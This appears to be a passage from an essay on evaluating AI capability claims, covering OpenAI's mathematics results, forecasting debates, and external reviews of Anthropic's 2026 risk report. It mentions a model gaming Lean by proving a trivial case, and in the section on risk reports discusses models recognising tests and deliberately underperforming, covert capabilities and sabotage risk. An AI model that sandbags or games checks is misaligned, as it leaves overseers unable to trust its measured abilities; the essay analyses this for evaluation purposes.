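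The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its procedure, its failure rate or the model's training. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean that would work only in mathematics. The figure of 4,000 addresses his complaint about the failure rate but doesn't resolve the rest, because a high success rate in mathematics is compatible with either explanation.

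A report should also describe the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort used to get a model's best performance. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 shows how much this can matter. The mathematicians who set its ten problems first tested models on them. According to Scientific American, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. Companies then put far more work into the challenge than the organisers had expected, and entrants solved more than half of the problems.

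Tools can make a comparison misleading too. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* criticises xAI's charts for including scores achieved with a Python tool on two competitions that people are meant to do by hand. Prompts matter because a question that mentions the right method may give away the main idea. Willison wanted to see the prompts behind OpenAI's ten August proofs. In October, OpenAI supplied prompts for only ten of the 372 results.

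It can be hard to tell how much people contributed, even to a famous result. Marcus writes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that professional mathematicians identified the unit distance counterexample within a long transcript, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a standard proof. They were acting as editors if the model had presented the counterexample as its answer, but they made an important choice if it was one of many candidates in the transcript. Outsiders can't tell which happened because OpenAI hasn't published the raw text.

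*DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* describes stricter rules for the First Proof challenge. Referees grade a model's proof and a person's proof without knowing which is which, and entrants must disclose the computing they used and any human involvement. Human referees are useful even where Lean is available, because a model can pass Lean's check by proving a trivial case of a badly stated problem.

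### From widening success to continued progress

In their 2025 debate, Demski and Tsvi disagreed about whether models' growing list of successes was a reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Tsvi put the chance that the AI companies' existing work would produce AGI by then at less than 4%.

Tsvi accepted that models were performing many new tasks, though he thought they still did badly on truly novel ones. He argued that concluding they would soon succeed on those too requires a further premise, perhaps that success has been spreading towards more novel tasks and will continue to. He asked what justifies that induction.

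Tsvi's doubt rests on a distinction between originating an idea and copying it. A child works out what a chair is before learning the word, whereas a language model gets the concept from text by people who already had it. Someone can still originate an idea that others already have by working it out for themselves. But if models mostly copy, their success on tasks that people have written about tells us little about how they would do on other tasks. He also says training text doesn't help much with discovery, because scientists publish their results and leave out most of the false starts.

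He also thinks people draw only half the lesson from each success. When a model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we should raise our opinion of the model, but also consider that the task needed less intelligence than we thought.

Demski replied that developers had already raised the limits on what models can learn. A model trained only to predict human text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because people don't have to recognise which answers are good. A model that combined known facts in long chains might eventually reach what Demski called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from what people already know.

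He also thought models could originate ideas to a small extent. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Tsvi objected that the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had. That is a good objection to this experiment, since every model has been trained on a great deal of text about Paris.

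Another participant compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each repaired weakness is followed by one nobody had thought of. Demski accepted the comparison but argued that developers who miss a weakness can try again, so they don't need a general theory of intelligence to keep making progress. He added that even models that aren't very creative might speed up AI research by freeing people to do the creative part. Tsvi expected that to less than double the speed of research, because the ideas that matter are too rare for researchers to find them faster just by having more time.

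Later results in mathematics have favoured Demski's view. Models went from answering textbook questions to solving problems that nobody had solved. They can't have copied those solutions whole, though they may have copied parts. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in one OpenAI document closely resembles a preprint from a decade earlier that OpenAI didn't cite. The complaint is based on a reading that stopped soon after the second page, so it is evidence of poor citation and perhaps of borrowing, but not that the main idea was borrowed.

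Tsvi could reply that open problems turned out to need less originality than people thought. Chess did turn out to need less general intelligence than many had assumed. But he could give this reply after any success, so it is persuasive only if he says beforehand which achievement would count. One fair test would be to train a model only on text from before an important idea was published and see whether it arrives at the idea.

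Scoring past forecasts checks the induction more directly. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, in competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
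| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

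He gives two reasons for his mistakes, both relevant to reading any trend. He had expected, as Tsvi had, a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight. He had also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects two more points each period will predict 10% three periods later, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%.

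Despite Todd's record, forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

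Forecasters on all sides tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident contained the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome.

The record therefore supports Demski's induction for benchmarks and mathematics over a year or two. A forecaster who predicts a sudden stop should have a reason for it. But we can't infer from the trend whether the same methods will produce new concepts in subjects without checkable answers, because hardly any of these forecasts were about that.

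### From right answers to trustworthy reasoning

Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is "more productive to talk about what [models] can do" than to ask whether they do it for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell partly agrees. She told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins through statistical associations that nobody understands, but its predictions seem to work. She still wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a model in subjects where they can't verify its answers.

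Suppose a model has learned to call any decision influenced by past spending a sunk cost fallacy. It will be right about the firm and its production line, but may well be wrong about the daughter finishing her father's boat. If 95 of 100 test questions are ordinary business cases, the model will score about 95%. A counsellor who asks it mainly about families might get bad advice most of the time, and would have no answer key to check it against.

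In mathematics, a checker catches an invalid proof, whatever produced it. Bubeck's position is therefore reasonable there, while Mitchell's is more reasonable for the counsellor. The right reasons need not be human reasons, however. The counsellor needs a model whose judgement remains sound when the case changes. Testers can examine this by varying cases, without first determining how the model works.

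Words such as "reasoning" and "thinking" can make this evidence seem unnecessary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND". A programmer who does this assumes what he should demonstrate, and may mislead other people and "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the part "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it performed part of understanding.

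His test is easy to apply to a chain of thought. "The model noticed its mistake" becomes "the model wrote 'wait', followed by a different number". Researchers can then check whether the first number affected the second. Dismissive names fail the test as well, since calling a model "autocomplete" doesn't show what it can't do.

### From failure to inability

A failure is evidence of inability only if a model with the ability would probably have succeeded. It might have failed because the prompt was unclear, the question was faulty, the answer wouldn't fit, or it had too few tries. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

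p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Apple's researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Even if all 25 failed, the model's true success rate might be as high as 11%. That rate is little use to someone who asks once, but someone who can make 40 attempts and check each answer would almost certainly get a solution.

Negative results also go out of date as models change. On 14 February 2026, Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". The results he described remain accurate for those models, but three months later they were a poor guide to what the best model could do in mathematics. On another benchmark, FrontierMath, scores rose from 2% to 24% with a single model, OpenAI's o3.

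How long a failure stays informative depends on its cause. If Bubeck is right that Apple's results came from a quirk of training, they stopped applying when developers changed the training. A limit that follows from how networks work should last longer. One example is the number of dependent steps a network can perform without writing any down, though larger models may raise that number. Researchers who report a failure should therefore say what they think caused it.

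Defenders of AI can abuse this argument by promising that the next model will fix everything. A model's age alone is not enough reason to dismiss its failure. Someone has to repeat the test on a current model, with suitable prompts and enough attempts, and publish the result even if the model fails again.

Evaluators of new models can have the opposite problem, because the tests may be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't set the upper limit on the model's abilities that it had hoped to. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, so it was less secure than one based on a clear failure on a well-designed test.

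### From a developer's report to a decision

Judgements of inability matter most when developers use them to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this in its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but concedes in its limitations that Anthropic may underestimate both these capabilities and how often models recognise tests. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, and its failure would then not be evidence of inability.

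In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

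For someone deciding whether to allow a more capable model, the reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities stops being reliable as those capabilities grow, and so does a sceptic's finding that models can't do something. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had judged a similar risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". That judgement covered the models of summer 2025 and doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

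Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a right of veto can have the same effect as hiding failed attempts, because if a company blocked every unfavourable review, the public would see only favourable ones. That is less of a worry here because this review contains criticism.

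METR had more access when it examined another section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but they may call for different decisions. A low risk might justify continuing to use the current models, while a crossed threshold is a reason to prepare before training the next ones.

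Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside reviewers face a more basic difficulty because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and because it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. More access won't solve this on its own, since reviewers also need claims precise enough to be proved wrong.

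In mathematics the claims are precise, but there have been disputes about disclosure and conduct. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reported in September that 24 Fields Medal winners had objected in a letter. OpenAI appeared to have overtaken Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians already working on the problem it solved. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026), OpenAI released several hundred more results in October partly to win mathematicians back. A month later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

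Some of these objections are about fairness, not what the model can do. The Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson rejects that complaint, though he wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to better standards. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to expand public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. On that view, a correct proof is valuable even if its discoverer behaved badly.

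The objection about transparency affects the evidence, but how much it matters depends on the decision. A mathematician who wants to use one of the theorems needs a checked proof and assurance that the formal statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A university considering whether to pay for similar searches needs the failure rate and the full cost. A government that wants to know whether the model could do other kinds of science needs results from those sciences, which even complete disclosure about the mathematics wouldn't provide.

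### What to look for in a capability report

A reader of any capability report should look for:

- the exact model, the date, and the prompts, tools and computing effort
- the number of problems and the number of tries at each, including failures
- who chose the problem, supplied ideas and selected the final answer
- who checked the answer, and how often that check approves bad ones
- whether the answer or its main idea could have been in the training data or the prompt
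- for a failure, its likely cause and whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model
- who could edit or block the report
- how far the tested cases differ from those where someone wants to rely on the model
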